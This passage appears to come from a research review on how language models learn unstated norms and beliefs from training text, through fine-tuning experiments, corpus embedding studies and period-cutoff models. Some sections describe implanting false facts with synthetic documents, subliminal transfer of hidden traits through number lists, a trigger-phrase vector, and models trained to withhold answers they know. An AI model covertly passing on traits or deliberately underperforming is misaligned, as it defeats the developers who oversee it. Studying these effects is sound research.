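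**Knowledge that other people hold the norm** is the hardest explanation to exclude, because a good model ought to have that knowledge. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) measures it directly, using more than 20 million examples built from the World Values Survey. In each example, a model gets a person's demographic details and has to predict their answer to a question about values. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the real spread of human answers on 75% of questions, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, on 11%. A model can do well on this test by knowing what people in a given country think about daughters, without sharing their views.

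Changing "Who will look after him?" to "Who should look after him?" can help separate this knowledge from the norm, because the prompt then calls for a recommendation instead of a forecast. A model with only the knowledge should favour the daughter less after the change. The researcher can also describe a family in which the son has always done the nursing and everyone is content. The son is then the likely carer, so a model that still suggests ringing the daughter is relying on something other than a forecast.

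### Reading direct and indirect results together

The most informative tests combine a direct question with at least one indirect measure, because each result changes the meaning of the other.

| | Indirect measures favour the norm | Indirect measures show no sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model endorses the norm when asked** | It may have adopted the norm. It may also be following a role, or a cue in the prompt that affects both results. | It may be agreeing to please the user, or it may have the norm and not apply it to these tasks. The indirect measures may also be too weak. |
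| **The model rejects the norm when asked** | Tuning may have suppressed the norm in direct answers only. The model may also be forecasting what families do, or reacting to word frequency or tone. | It may never have learned the norm, or tuning may have removed it. The norm may also survive in a setting that nobody has tested. |

If a model rejects the norm but still gives the daughter most of the rota, the researcher can test the same continuations on the base model it was tuned from. A similar preference in the base model would mean that the tendency predates tuning, but not that it is a norm. Testing for a norm requires the items about guilt and the switch from "will" to "should". Probes of a model's internal activations, covered in a later section, offer another kind of evidence.

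## Experiments that train models on text expressing a belief it never states

Comparing a tuned model with its base model can show that a tendency predates tuning, but not which texts it came from. Researchers can get closer to identifying the source by *fine-tuning* an existing model (training it further) on a small set of chosen texts and looking for changes. Nobody seems to have done this with a norm that the texts only presuppose. Several experiments come close, and the earliest of them used plain facts instead of norms.

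### Facts scattered over many texts

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about distances, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but the name Paris never appeared, and every known city in the statements was at least 2,000 km away. When the researchers asked what country City 50337 was in, or what people eat there, the model answered correctly more often than it would have by guessing.

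In another task, each training example showed the result of a single coin flip, and after many examples the model could report whether the coin was biased. Learning a norm is more like this task than the city task, because one story in which a daughter moves home to nurse her father proves nothing, and only the pattern across many stories is informative. But a coin's bias is a fact about how often something happens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn from scattered cases that something *ought* to happen.

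GPT-3.5 learned more from training on these examples than from seeing them in a prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in a prompt, the model essentially failed at both the city and coin tasks. However, they did not let it reason in writing, and they had chosen tasks that suited training. Even so, a model that misses an unstated norm in one passage may still have learned that norm from thousands of similar passages. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both, but this kind of learning remained unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns.

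In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied preferences rather than facts. They trained models to always choose a risky option over a safe one, using examples that never labelled the choice as risky. When the researchers asked these models about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, stating a preference that their training examples had only shown.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated versions of these experiments on Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to find out what the training changes inside a model. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own matrices of parameters alone and learns a small addition to each:

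W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

W₀ is the original matrix. B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, r is the length of their short side (the *rank*), and α scales the addition.

In most of the tasks, the added matrices had nearly the same effect whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They pushed its internal activations along a single direction. Wang and colleagues then trained a single fixed vector in place of the matrices, and it worked about as well. In the model trained to play safe, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers' explanation is that the model already had a general concept of caution, and that strengthening it was an easy way to fit the examples.

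If norms work the same way, stories that take a daughter's duty for granted might strengthen a broad concept the model already has, such as tradition. The model would then also become more traditional about marriage or religion, and researchers who tested it only on questions about daughters would mistake this for learning one norm. However, a fixed vector can have different effects in different situations. Wang and colleagues found one that made the model choose riskily when a trigger phrase was present and safely when it was absent. A single vector could therefore also make the model give different advice about daughters and sons.

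### Six beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question of unstated values. They started from Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's rules for living, passing thoughts, ways of coping, memory and explanations of events. If a model trained only on the passing thoughts acquires the belief behind them, the other things that belief shapes should change too.

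The training text covered 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, paired with questions like "What went through your mind?" For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a reply as someone holding each of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. This gave 343 replies per belief (342 for "lovable"). Software rejected replies that labelled the belief, and words naming it appeared in at most 1.2% of the remaining replies.

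In an invented example, someone whose bus is late says, "Typical, I picked the wrong one again." The remark doesn't mention ability, but a reader who wonders why the speaker takes the blame for a late bus will probably infer a belief about ability. Most of the training text therefore seems to imply the belief the way "I have a sister" implies a norm.

Wu and colleagues trained six copies of each of ten open models, one copy per belief. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, and counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. They analysed the five kinds of question that did not appear in training.

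Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. The rate rose in all ten models and for all five kinds of question. It rose most for general statements about the self, by 19 to 32 points, although the training replies contained very few of them. As in the experiment on risk, the models generalized from examples that display something to sentences that state it.

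### Ruling out simpler explanations

Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model, so Wu and colleagues also trained copies of three models on neutral replies to the same situations. In every comparison, the copies trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral copies did. This included the belief in one's own worth, which models also chose more often after neutral training.

Copied wording explains little of the result. None of the 576 test replies appeared word for word in the training text, and removing the test items closest to it changed the results by at most 2.2 points. A general shift in mood explains more, since models trained on one negative belief also chose other negative replies more often. But among replies with the right tone, they picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split among the three. The exception was "unlovable",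 where training raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians had also found these two beliefs hard to tell apart.

As a control, Wu and colleagues had two language models rate every training sentence from 1 to 7 for how easily a reader could infer the belief from it. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) on either the easier half or the harder half. Training on the easier half moved the models' answers by 21.7 points, and training on the harder half moved them by 17.4, about a fifth less. Emotional intensity may explain some of this difference, because the harder sentences were also less emotional. When emotional intensity was matched, the shifts were 20.6 and 17.8 points.

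The harder half still contained some clues, since its average ratings ran from 2.2 to 3.2 depending on the belief. The experiment also compared only two degrees of implying a belief. No copy trained on sentences that state a belief outright, such as "I am incapable", so the experiment can't show whether stating it would have worked better.

### Who is speaking

The effect also depended on how the training text presented the sentences. Wu and colleagues put the same sentences into four settings and measured how many points the model moved towards the trained belief.

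| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Gemma 4 (E4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Differences in how well the models learned the sentences can't explain the order, because they learned them about equally well in all four settings, and Qwen3 learned the worksheet best. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, while models trained on their own replies did the reverse.

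This matters for values absorbed from ordinary text, because base models learn from novels, articles and forum posts, which are closer to Sam's thoughts than to an assistant's replies. The table suggests that such text can shift what a model says in its own voice, though less than training on replies does. But instruction tuning had already given all ten models a voice of their own. A base model might respond differently because it has no settled voice.

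Mixed sources weakened the effect. When the researchers replaced some of the replies with neutral ones, the model became less specific about the target belief, and even less so when the replacements expressed another belief. Real collections of text also mix authors who take opposite norms for granted.

### Knowing the answer and not giving it

To look for effects on unrelated tasks, Wu and colleagues also gave the models 817 multiple-choice factual questions, with and without the option "I don't know". Without that option, copies trained on "incapable" and "capable" got about the same number right. With it, on questions that both had answered correctly, the "incapable" copies assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" copies did. In Qwen3, the probabilities were 20.3% for "incapable" and 3.6% for "capable".

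The training text gave the copies few examples of "I don't know" to imitate. The phrase occurred in four of the 343 "incapable" replies and in five of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" copies showed a smaller effect. The researchers had predicted that the effect would be largest for beliefs about competence. They also correctly predicted that "worthless" copies would be less willing than "worthy" ones to state their own needs.

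Other results fitted the theory less well. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. Models trained on positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, the opposite of the prediction. On standard questionnaires about self-esteem and loneliness, scores depended mostly on the tone of the belief rather than its subject.

Part of what the models learned also resembles the fixed push that Wang and colleagues found. Adding a single direction to an untrained model's activations reproduced, at best, 30% to 60% of the shift. This fits the earlier finding that one model showed most of the shift in almost any situation. Learning a norm about daughters is more demanding, because the model must respond differently when the only child is a son.

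The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a belief from a few hundred remarks that rarely state it. It is weaker evidence about norms, because "I am incapable" is a description and "I am worthless" is a judgement, but neither is a claim about what anyone should do.

### When the hints are too weak

Training models on tastes that are linked to politics in people did not give the models the expected politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and the other learned 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

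He had registered nine political questions in advance, and the models answered each on a scale from 0 to 9. Both copies' answers shifted from the original model's, usually in similar ways and in no consistent political direction. For example, both became more favorable to gun rights and to abortion. When asked to explain their more extreme answers, the copies sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

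Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model normally says it doesn't have, or that training may have made them less coherent. A third copy, trained on teams from all over the country, would have helped to test these explanations. Each answer in Terry's data is also weak evidence about the speaker, since plenty of liberals support Clemson, a university team in South Carolina. Nobody has 99 favourite teams, so the answers together don't resemble those of any real fan. Many of the remarks in Wu and colleagues' data, by contrast, are hard to make sense of without the belief.

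An experiment with preference tuning used even weaker hints. Researchers took neutral conversations rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, and tuned four copies of a small model, each on about 600 pairs of answers ranked by people from one country. They then compared how the copies and the public in each country answered international opinion surveys. No copy matched its own country reliably better than it matched the others, and the British copy came slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean copy did. The copies differed slightly in style, with the American copy using more colons, for example, but a classifier that tried to tell American from British answers by style was right only 53% of the time.

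The model had only half a billion parameters, so the experiment is a weak test of what current systems would absorb. But the result is consistent with the earlier calculation about "even his sons helped", because a preference between two answers about holiday plans may contain almost no information about a rater's views on religion.

### Traits without meaning

Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told one model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a second model on the lists. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. A reader can find the unstated belief in the remark about the bus, but no reader could find the preference for cats in these numbers, which makes it a hidden signal instead.

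The two effects also behave differently. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in open models appeared only at some LoRA ranks and disappeared when training adjusted all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Wu and colleagues' models, by contrast, kept much of their shift when the prompt changed. Describing the belief in a prompt, without training, produced similar behaviour in 14 of 16 cases, as one would expect if the belief's meaning is responsible.

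Nief and colleagues' finding still gives reason for caution about other experiments. Wu and colleagues also trained with LoRA, as did Terry, and neither study reported results from adjusting all the parameters, which is how developers normally train base models. The effects may well occur with full training too, but researchers need to test this.

### Assertion against description

People can find presupposed claims more persuasive than stated ones, but some evidence suggests that plain statement works better for models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tried to implant false facts in models by training them on invented documents. The first documents were poor. They referred to the facts vaguely, gave contradictory background details and contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". Anthropic's model Claude then revised one feature at a time. Making the documents reinforce the fact more directly, or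 making them more consistent, greatly strengthened the trained model's belief, while making them look more realistic had much less effect. But vague documents may also contain less information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating the same information more directly.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of wording in text about animal welfare. They wrote 1,000 matched pairs of short passages, 100 for each feature, on subjects from slaughterhouses to pets. In one pair testing moral vocabulary, one passage has "a moral duty to extract trapped animals" from ventilation shafts where the other has "a protocol" for it. For each feature, they fine-tuned base models separately on the passages with it and the passages without it. They did this with two models and five random seeds, for a total of 200 training runs.

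Each trained model then scored two prewritten answers to each of 50 questions. One answer favoured animal welfare, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The table shows how much the feature raised or lowered the model's preference for the pro-welfare answer, as a difference in log-probability per token. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

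| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative adjectives ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Told as a story | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening right now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | no significant effect |
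| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A difference of 0.174 means that moral vocabulary raised the ratio between the two answers' average token probabilities by about 19% (e^0.174 ≈ 1.19). Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from training text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. They advise people who write about animals to assert a position.

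The table supports this only in part. Several features that strengthened the stance assert nothing about right and wrong. In one of the stories, a crew member opens a vent, spots a trapped animal and carefully begins to free it. The passage never says that the animal deserves rescue, but a reader will probably assume that the crew member thinks so. This is close to a text with an unstated value. Stories of this kind shifted Llama's stance almost as much as moral vocabulary did, though they shifted Mistral's much less.

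The certainty passages are harder to explain as lessons in values. In one pair, sensors have either "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is in a shaft or only suggested it. Neither version takes a position on animals, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama. Brazilek and Dunn mention a possible reason, which is that the answers in their test that favour animals are worded slightly more directly, while the others make more concessions. A model trained on confident prose might therefore prefer the answers that favour animals for their style, and one trained on hedged prose might prefer the others. The result for hedging could have the same cause.

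In an earlier version of the study, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these almost disappeared when the two passages in each pair shared more of their words about animals. The models had been learning words such as "cruelty". The final test avoids this problem because the two answers to each question share nearly all such words, but the training passages still have it.

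Both base models also chose the answer favouring animal welfare for 48 of the 50 questions. After training, most of the Llama copies scored lower than the base model, including many trained on passages with a strengthening feature. Moral vocabulary raised the score from 0.774 to 0.891, but certainty lowered it to 0.688. Certainty counts as strengthening only because uncertain passages lowered the score further, to 0.496. For Llama, the experiment mostly measures which wording least weakens a value the model already had.

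Texts that state a belief and texts that only presuppose it may also reinforce each other. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots, but no examples of how they talk. The description of one chatbot, Axolotl, said it used words that begin with vowels. When the researchers later trained the model on answers with more and more such words, it picked up the habit better than a copy that had never seen the description. A few sermons on what daughters owe their fathers might similarly make a model learn more from thousands of stories that presuppose this duty, though nobody has tested this for norms.

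### From survey answers to behaviour, and from plain text to hints

If stating a value is an effective way to teach it, the effect should extend to tasks that don't mention the value. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to rate sentences such as "I believe that open and honest communication is key" on a scale from 1 to 6. In each run, they lowered the ratings for one of 20 values and left the others unchanged. The models' ratings of new sentences about that value fell by about two points on average.

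The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They measured the change by adding the fall in the probability of the judgement someone committed to the value would make to the rise in the probability of the judgement a less committed person would make. The total averaged 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3, 2.9 in Llama 3.1 and 0.9 in Falcon3. The results varied widely between values. Lowering the importance of personal security moved Qwen3's judgements 34 points in the expected direction and Falcon3's six points in the opposite direction, though both models had learned to rate it lower.

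In text adventure games, ratings chosen to discourage power-seeking reduced it by about a fifth in Qwen3 and did not reduce it in the other two models. Qwen3 had sought more power to begin with, so there was more to reduce. A model can therefore learn to disown a stated value while still acting on it.

Nie and colleagues trace one failure to the wording of their statements. The statements about getting along with other people dealt with manners, such as saying please and thank you, while the Reddit posts classed under the same value were about boundaries and difficult relationships. Training on a statement teaches a model only the part of a value that the statement covers. Stories might work better because they show what a norm requires in many situations, but the study did not train on stories or anything similar.

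*Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (Stramiglio, Schimmenti et al., 2025) compares plain statements with hints, but the hints concern facts rather than values. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each short biography. For example, one version says that a man is a television actor, and the other says that he is "showcasing his talent in various television productions". The researchers trained three small models to identify people's occupations.

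| Training text | Test text | Llama 3.2 (1B) | DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Explicit | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Explicit | Implicit | 72% | 67% | 58% |
| Implicit | Implicit | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Both | Implicit | 93% | 91% | 93% |

Models trained only on plain statements did much worse with hints, and training on hints removed the difficulty. The researchers therefore think the models lacked practice, not ability. Each biography was in the model's input when it answered, so the experiment tested reading and shows nothing about what the model would later believe. The result is useful for searching a large collection of text for norms, because a program trained on examples that state a norm will probably miss many passages that only rely on it.

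### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates presupposition. Wu and colleagues trained models on beliefs that were mostly implied, without a comparison set of stated beliefs, while Nie and colleagues used only stated beliefs. Brazilek and Dunn compared kinds of wording, but replacing "a moral duty" with "a protocol" changes the claim as well as its wording. Isolating presupposition requires keeping the norm the same and changing only whether the sentence asserts it or takes it for granted.

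The passages about Ana in the discussion of test design do this for the stated, presupposed and implied forms of a norm. A fourth form uses a linking word, as in "Her father was ill. Ana was his daughter, so she moved in." Its control replaces "so" with "and". Because "so" may convey only what daughters usually do, this form is the most likely to teach a model to predict what daughters do instead of teaching it what they should do.

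Equal exposure means that the model sees the same number of passages in each form, of the same length and equally often. Human readers should also recover the norm from each form about equally often. Otherwise the implied form could do worse only because many of its passages failed to imply the norm. The small effects in Mistral suggest that 100 passages are too few for a larger model, so the researcher should try several amounts, perhaps from 100 to 10,000.

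Models already have expectations about daughters, just as Brazilek and Dunn's models already favoured animals. A researcher can allow for this by training half the copies on the opposite norm, that sons and not daughters should look after their fathers. Suppose that D is the difference in differences described earlier, which measures how much more readily a model treats a daughter's nursing as ordinary than a son's. The effect of one form of text is then

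E = ½ (D after training on the daughters' norm − D after training on the sons' norm)

If, for example, D is 0.26 after the first kind of training and 0.06 after the second, E is 0.10. The average of the two D values, 0.16, reflects expectations the model already had and anything that both kinds of training changed equally, including its tone. If D is 0.15 and 0.13 for the control passages, their E is 0.01, so 0.09 of the effect comes from the form itself.

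The four forms need only three controls, because the stated and presupposed forms share one. That makes seven sets of passages, each in two directions. With five random seeds and two models, this takes 7 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 140 training runs, fewer than Brazilek and Dunn carried out. One model should be a base model and the other its instruction-tuned version. The passages should be ordinary documents, because that is how other people's norms normally appear in training data. A few runs should train all the parameters, in case the effect depends on LoRA. One person or model should write all the versions, so that any hidden signal in the writing is the same in each.

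The measures should include a direct question, but the indirect ones matter more: the care rota, the items about guilt, and the question "Which days should my sister do?" They should also cover related norms, such as whether wives should nurse their husbands, to detect whether training has made the model more traditional in general.

If the stated and presupposed forms have equal effects on every measure, it makes little difference to a model whether a writer asserts a norm or assumes it, and counting assertions in training data will miss much of what models learn. If the stated form changes mainly the answer to the direct question and the presupposed form changes mainly the rota, a developer who checks only what a model says about daughters will miss most of the presupposed form's effect. The presupposed form might also change only stories about people like Ana, in which case the model would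 have learned how certain authors write, and its own advice would be unaffected.

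## Evidence from corpora and from models trained on one period's writing

Fine-tuning experiments start from models that have already learned assumptions about daughters, and the training text those assumptions came from is usually secret or too large to search. To study the source more directly, researchers can measure which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text (a *corpus*), or train a model from scratch on writing whose date and origin they know.

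### The company words keep

*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that words for women occur near words for family more often than words for men do. Many such patterns also appear in children's books and television programmes. A pattern like this can arise without any writer asserting anything about women's duties.

Researchers measure these patterns with *word embeddings*. A program goes through a corpus and gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors then shows how strongly the text associates the two words. To find out whether a corpus favours flowers over insects, a researcher calculates

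A = [sim(flower, lucky) − sim(flower, disaster)] − [sim(insect, lucky) − sim(insect, disaster)]

and averages the result over many pleasant and unpleasant words. A positive number means that the text links flowers more closely to good things. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, argue that the method can detect subtle biases that a text may not communicate explicitly.

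The Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people, has the same structure. People use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If they are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, this counts as a preference for flowers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results agree only weakly with what people say about their own attitudes. Psychologists traditionally took the results to reveal attitudes that people cannot or will not report. But embeddings show similar associations, so people may also pick up these associations from the language around them.

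*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) compared associations in text with attitudes inferred from reaction times and attitudes people declared. The attitude data covered 55 topics, such as rich and poor or dogs and cats, and came from about 100,000 English speakers in the United States. Associations in present-day English were strongly related to the reaction-time results but not to the declared attitudes. The relationship with reaction times also held for English books from the past 200 years and for most of the 53 other languages tested. These are correlations, so they don't show whether text shapes attitudes, attitudes shape text, or both.

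In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used language data to predict attitudes on 95 topics. Their best method accounted for 26% of the variation between topics in reaction-time results, but for no more than 13% in any of 11 kinds of self-report. Among the self-reports, it best predicted people's opinions of their culture's attitudes, rather than their own attitudes. This fits the idea that text carries what a community treats as accepted, including things that many of its members would not endorse.

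The gap between stated and unstated attitudes may depend on the subject. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that embeddings on average closely match survey answers about what certain kinds of people are like.

None of these studies separates stated from unstated values. A sermon on filial duty, a news item about a sickbed and a protest against expecting daughters to care for sick parents all bring "daughter" closer to "nurse". The results can also reflect the wrong sense of a word. Bhatia and Walasek's model wrongly predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. And liking dogs more than cats involves no claim about what anyone ought to do.

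*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) reports direct and indirect tests of how people and language models view a Dutch street variety that borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. The 83 people analysed strongly associated it with people from migrant backgrounds on both tests. The models consistently made the same association on the indirect test, the larger and newer ones more strongly, and their answers on the direct test resembled people's. However, people readily admit to this association, and models may behave differently with a norm that people hesitate to declare. Oldenhof and colleagues also warn that "implicit" describes only how a researcher questions a model, and doesn't imply that the model has automatic reactions separate from its considered ones.

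### Models with a cutoff date

A model trained only on text from before 1913 cannot have learned a norm from later writing, so if it treats a daughter's nursing as ordinary, modern texts are not the reason. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe several such models and introduce their own, TypewriterLM. The quality of the evidence about these models' values varies widely.

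| Model | Training text | Parameters | Evidence that bears on its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | A count of words in the corpus, a map of 50 words, single samples |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | Tests of knowledge and general ability |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | Up to 349 million | Two single samples and a screen of 2,577 continuations |
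| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | A general description by its makers |
| Talkie-1930 | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | The probabilities it gives to authentic period answers |

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) counted 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones in the TimeCapsule training corpus, a ratio of five to one. The count describes only the training text. The ratio may partly reflect the choice of documents, since 37% are parliamentary or legal.

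The paper's map of 50 words describes the model itself. "Progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", whereas in a modern model it lies near "improvement" and "machine". But an opponent of empire would also write about progress and conquest together, so the closeness of these words doesn't show approval of empire. The two models differ in design as well as in period.

Single samples are even weaker evidence. Given the word "computer", TimeCapsule produced a phrase about a lung "enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus". Grigorian and Yaghoobian explain this by linking computing to life-insurance tables, and those tables to lung disease. But a small model given an unfamiliar word might equally have drifted into medical prose, which makes up 7% of its training documents.

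*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) separates examples of prejudiced output from measurements of how often it occurs. When Kocur prompted his Polish models with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This shows only that a prompt naming the topic can bring out the prejudice. To measure how often it appears unprompted, he used openings from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model named one in 12.4% of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced.

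Those figures suggest a rate of about 1% of all continuations (12.4% × 3/32), but the 95% interval for the hand-read share spans a factor of seven. Automated judging would not have settled the rate, because five modern language models differed by a factor of 6.3 in how often they labeled text as prejudiced. The screen also can't detect prejudice that a text presupposes without naming a group.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made Ranke-4B, write in *History LLMs* that models trained on one period's writing reproduce that period's normative judgments more reliably than prompted modern models do, but they give no figures for this. The design is promising because researchers could compare versions with different training cutoffs to see when a norm weakened.

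Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a model on a much smaller corpus of 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. Novels are a good place to look for norms that writers presuppose. They then trained a second network to split the model's internal activity into simpler parts. Some of these parts responded selectively to short phrases about gender, family, marriage or duty, with gender and kinship the most prominent. But the phrases named their subjects explicitly, as "His wife" does, so a model could respond to them without having learned what the novelists expected of a wife.

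### Keeping the present out of the tuning data

A cutoff date for the original training text does not keep later assumptions out of a model if modern people or models write its instruction-tuning examples. Luo and colleagues argue that neither removing later facts from the examples nor telling a modern model to imitate old prose is enough, because the choice and combination of words still come from the present.

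In an invented example, a modern model answers a question about a sick father with "Ask your brother to do his share." The answer contains no fact from after 1913, but "his share" presupposes that caring for the father is partly the brother's job. Training a period model on thousands of answers like this could teach it a modern norm that no one stated.

For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if every word in it came from a particular pre-1913 passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded answers that broke the rule, allowing for scanning errors and different forms of a word. They trained one version of the model on about 1,000 such examples and another on 287,860.

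The rule controls vocabulary better than it controls values. A passage containing "Daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers" supplies all the words for "Sons, not daughters, should look after their fathers." Modern models also helped build both sets. Claude wrote the questions for the smaller set, which people then reviewed, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep in both. If that model rated an old-fashioned answer unhelpful, removing the answer could also remove the norm behind it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could have leaked into the model without their tests detecting it.

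Later writing also gets into the original training text. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced the error to a library catalogue that dated a whole series by its first volume. A misdated volume can introduce modern norms as well as modern facts.

The restriction does not seem to make a model useless. In paired comparisons, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a period model tuned on freely written modern answers. But TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, so the restriction may have hurt its performance. A researcher could measure how many values the tuning data bring in by tuning the same period model with and without the restriction and comparing the results.

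### Modern models writing as if it were 1914

Asking a modern model to write like someone from the past would cost much less than training one on that period's writing. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave GPT-4o each passage and its date, asked for a continuation in the same style, and had a separate program estimate when each continuation was written.

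The estimated dates of each model's passages were compared with those of real passages, using a measure on which zero means the two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example and 0.350 after 20, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages scored 0.002.

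Expert readers were harder to fool. For this test, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, from the causes of beriberi to non-European places, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them, holding back the passages used to test it. Readers saw four answers to a question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Fine-tuning had made the style convincing but left some signs that a model had written the answers. The test doesn't show whether readers noticed wrong facts, wrong attitudes or awkward prose.

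Attitudes are particularly hard to judge. In an earlier attempt, experts rated individual answers as plausible or anachronistic, and one difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric a writer from 1914 should sound.

Newer models imitate period writing better than older ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. On its writing tasks, where authentic answers average 90, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, compared with 26 for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra's style was off by only four years on average. But recent models still exaggerate whatever departs from modern norms, for example by making female characters too pious. One possible reason is that a modern reader would remark on piety that a novelist of 1884 could take for granted. If so, a modern model imitating a Victorian would tend to state norms that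 real Victorians presupposed.

Talkie-1930 was weaker at free writing but did best when models were scored by the probability they assigned to the authentic answers. On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, its base model preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for a Talkie model of the same size trained on web text. Comparing these two models is close to a controlled test of period against modern training text, but it measures a mixture of style, knowledge and attitude.

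The researchers suggest that such probabilities could be used to study norms more directly. One could take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to it for different dates, countries and genres. Behavior condemned in conduct books might already appear as normal in fiction. The researchers judge that none of the models they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

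### What survives in print

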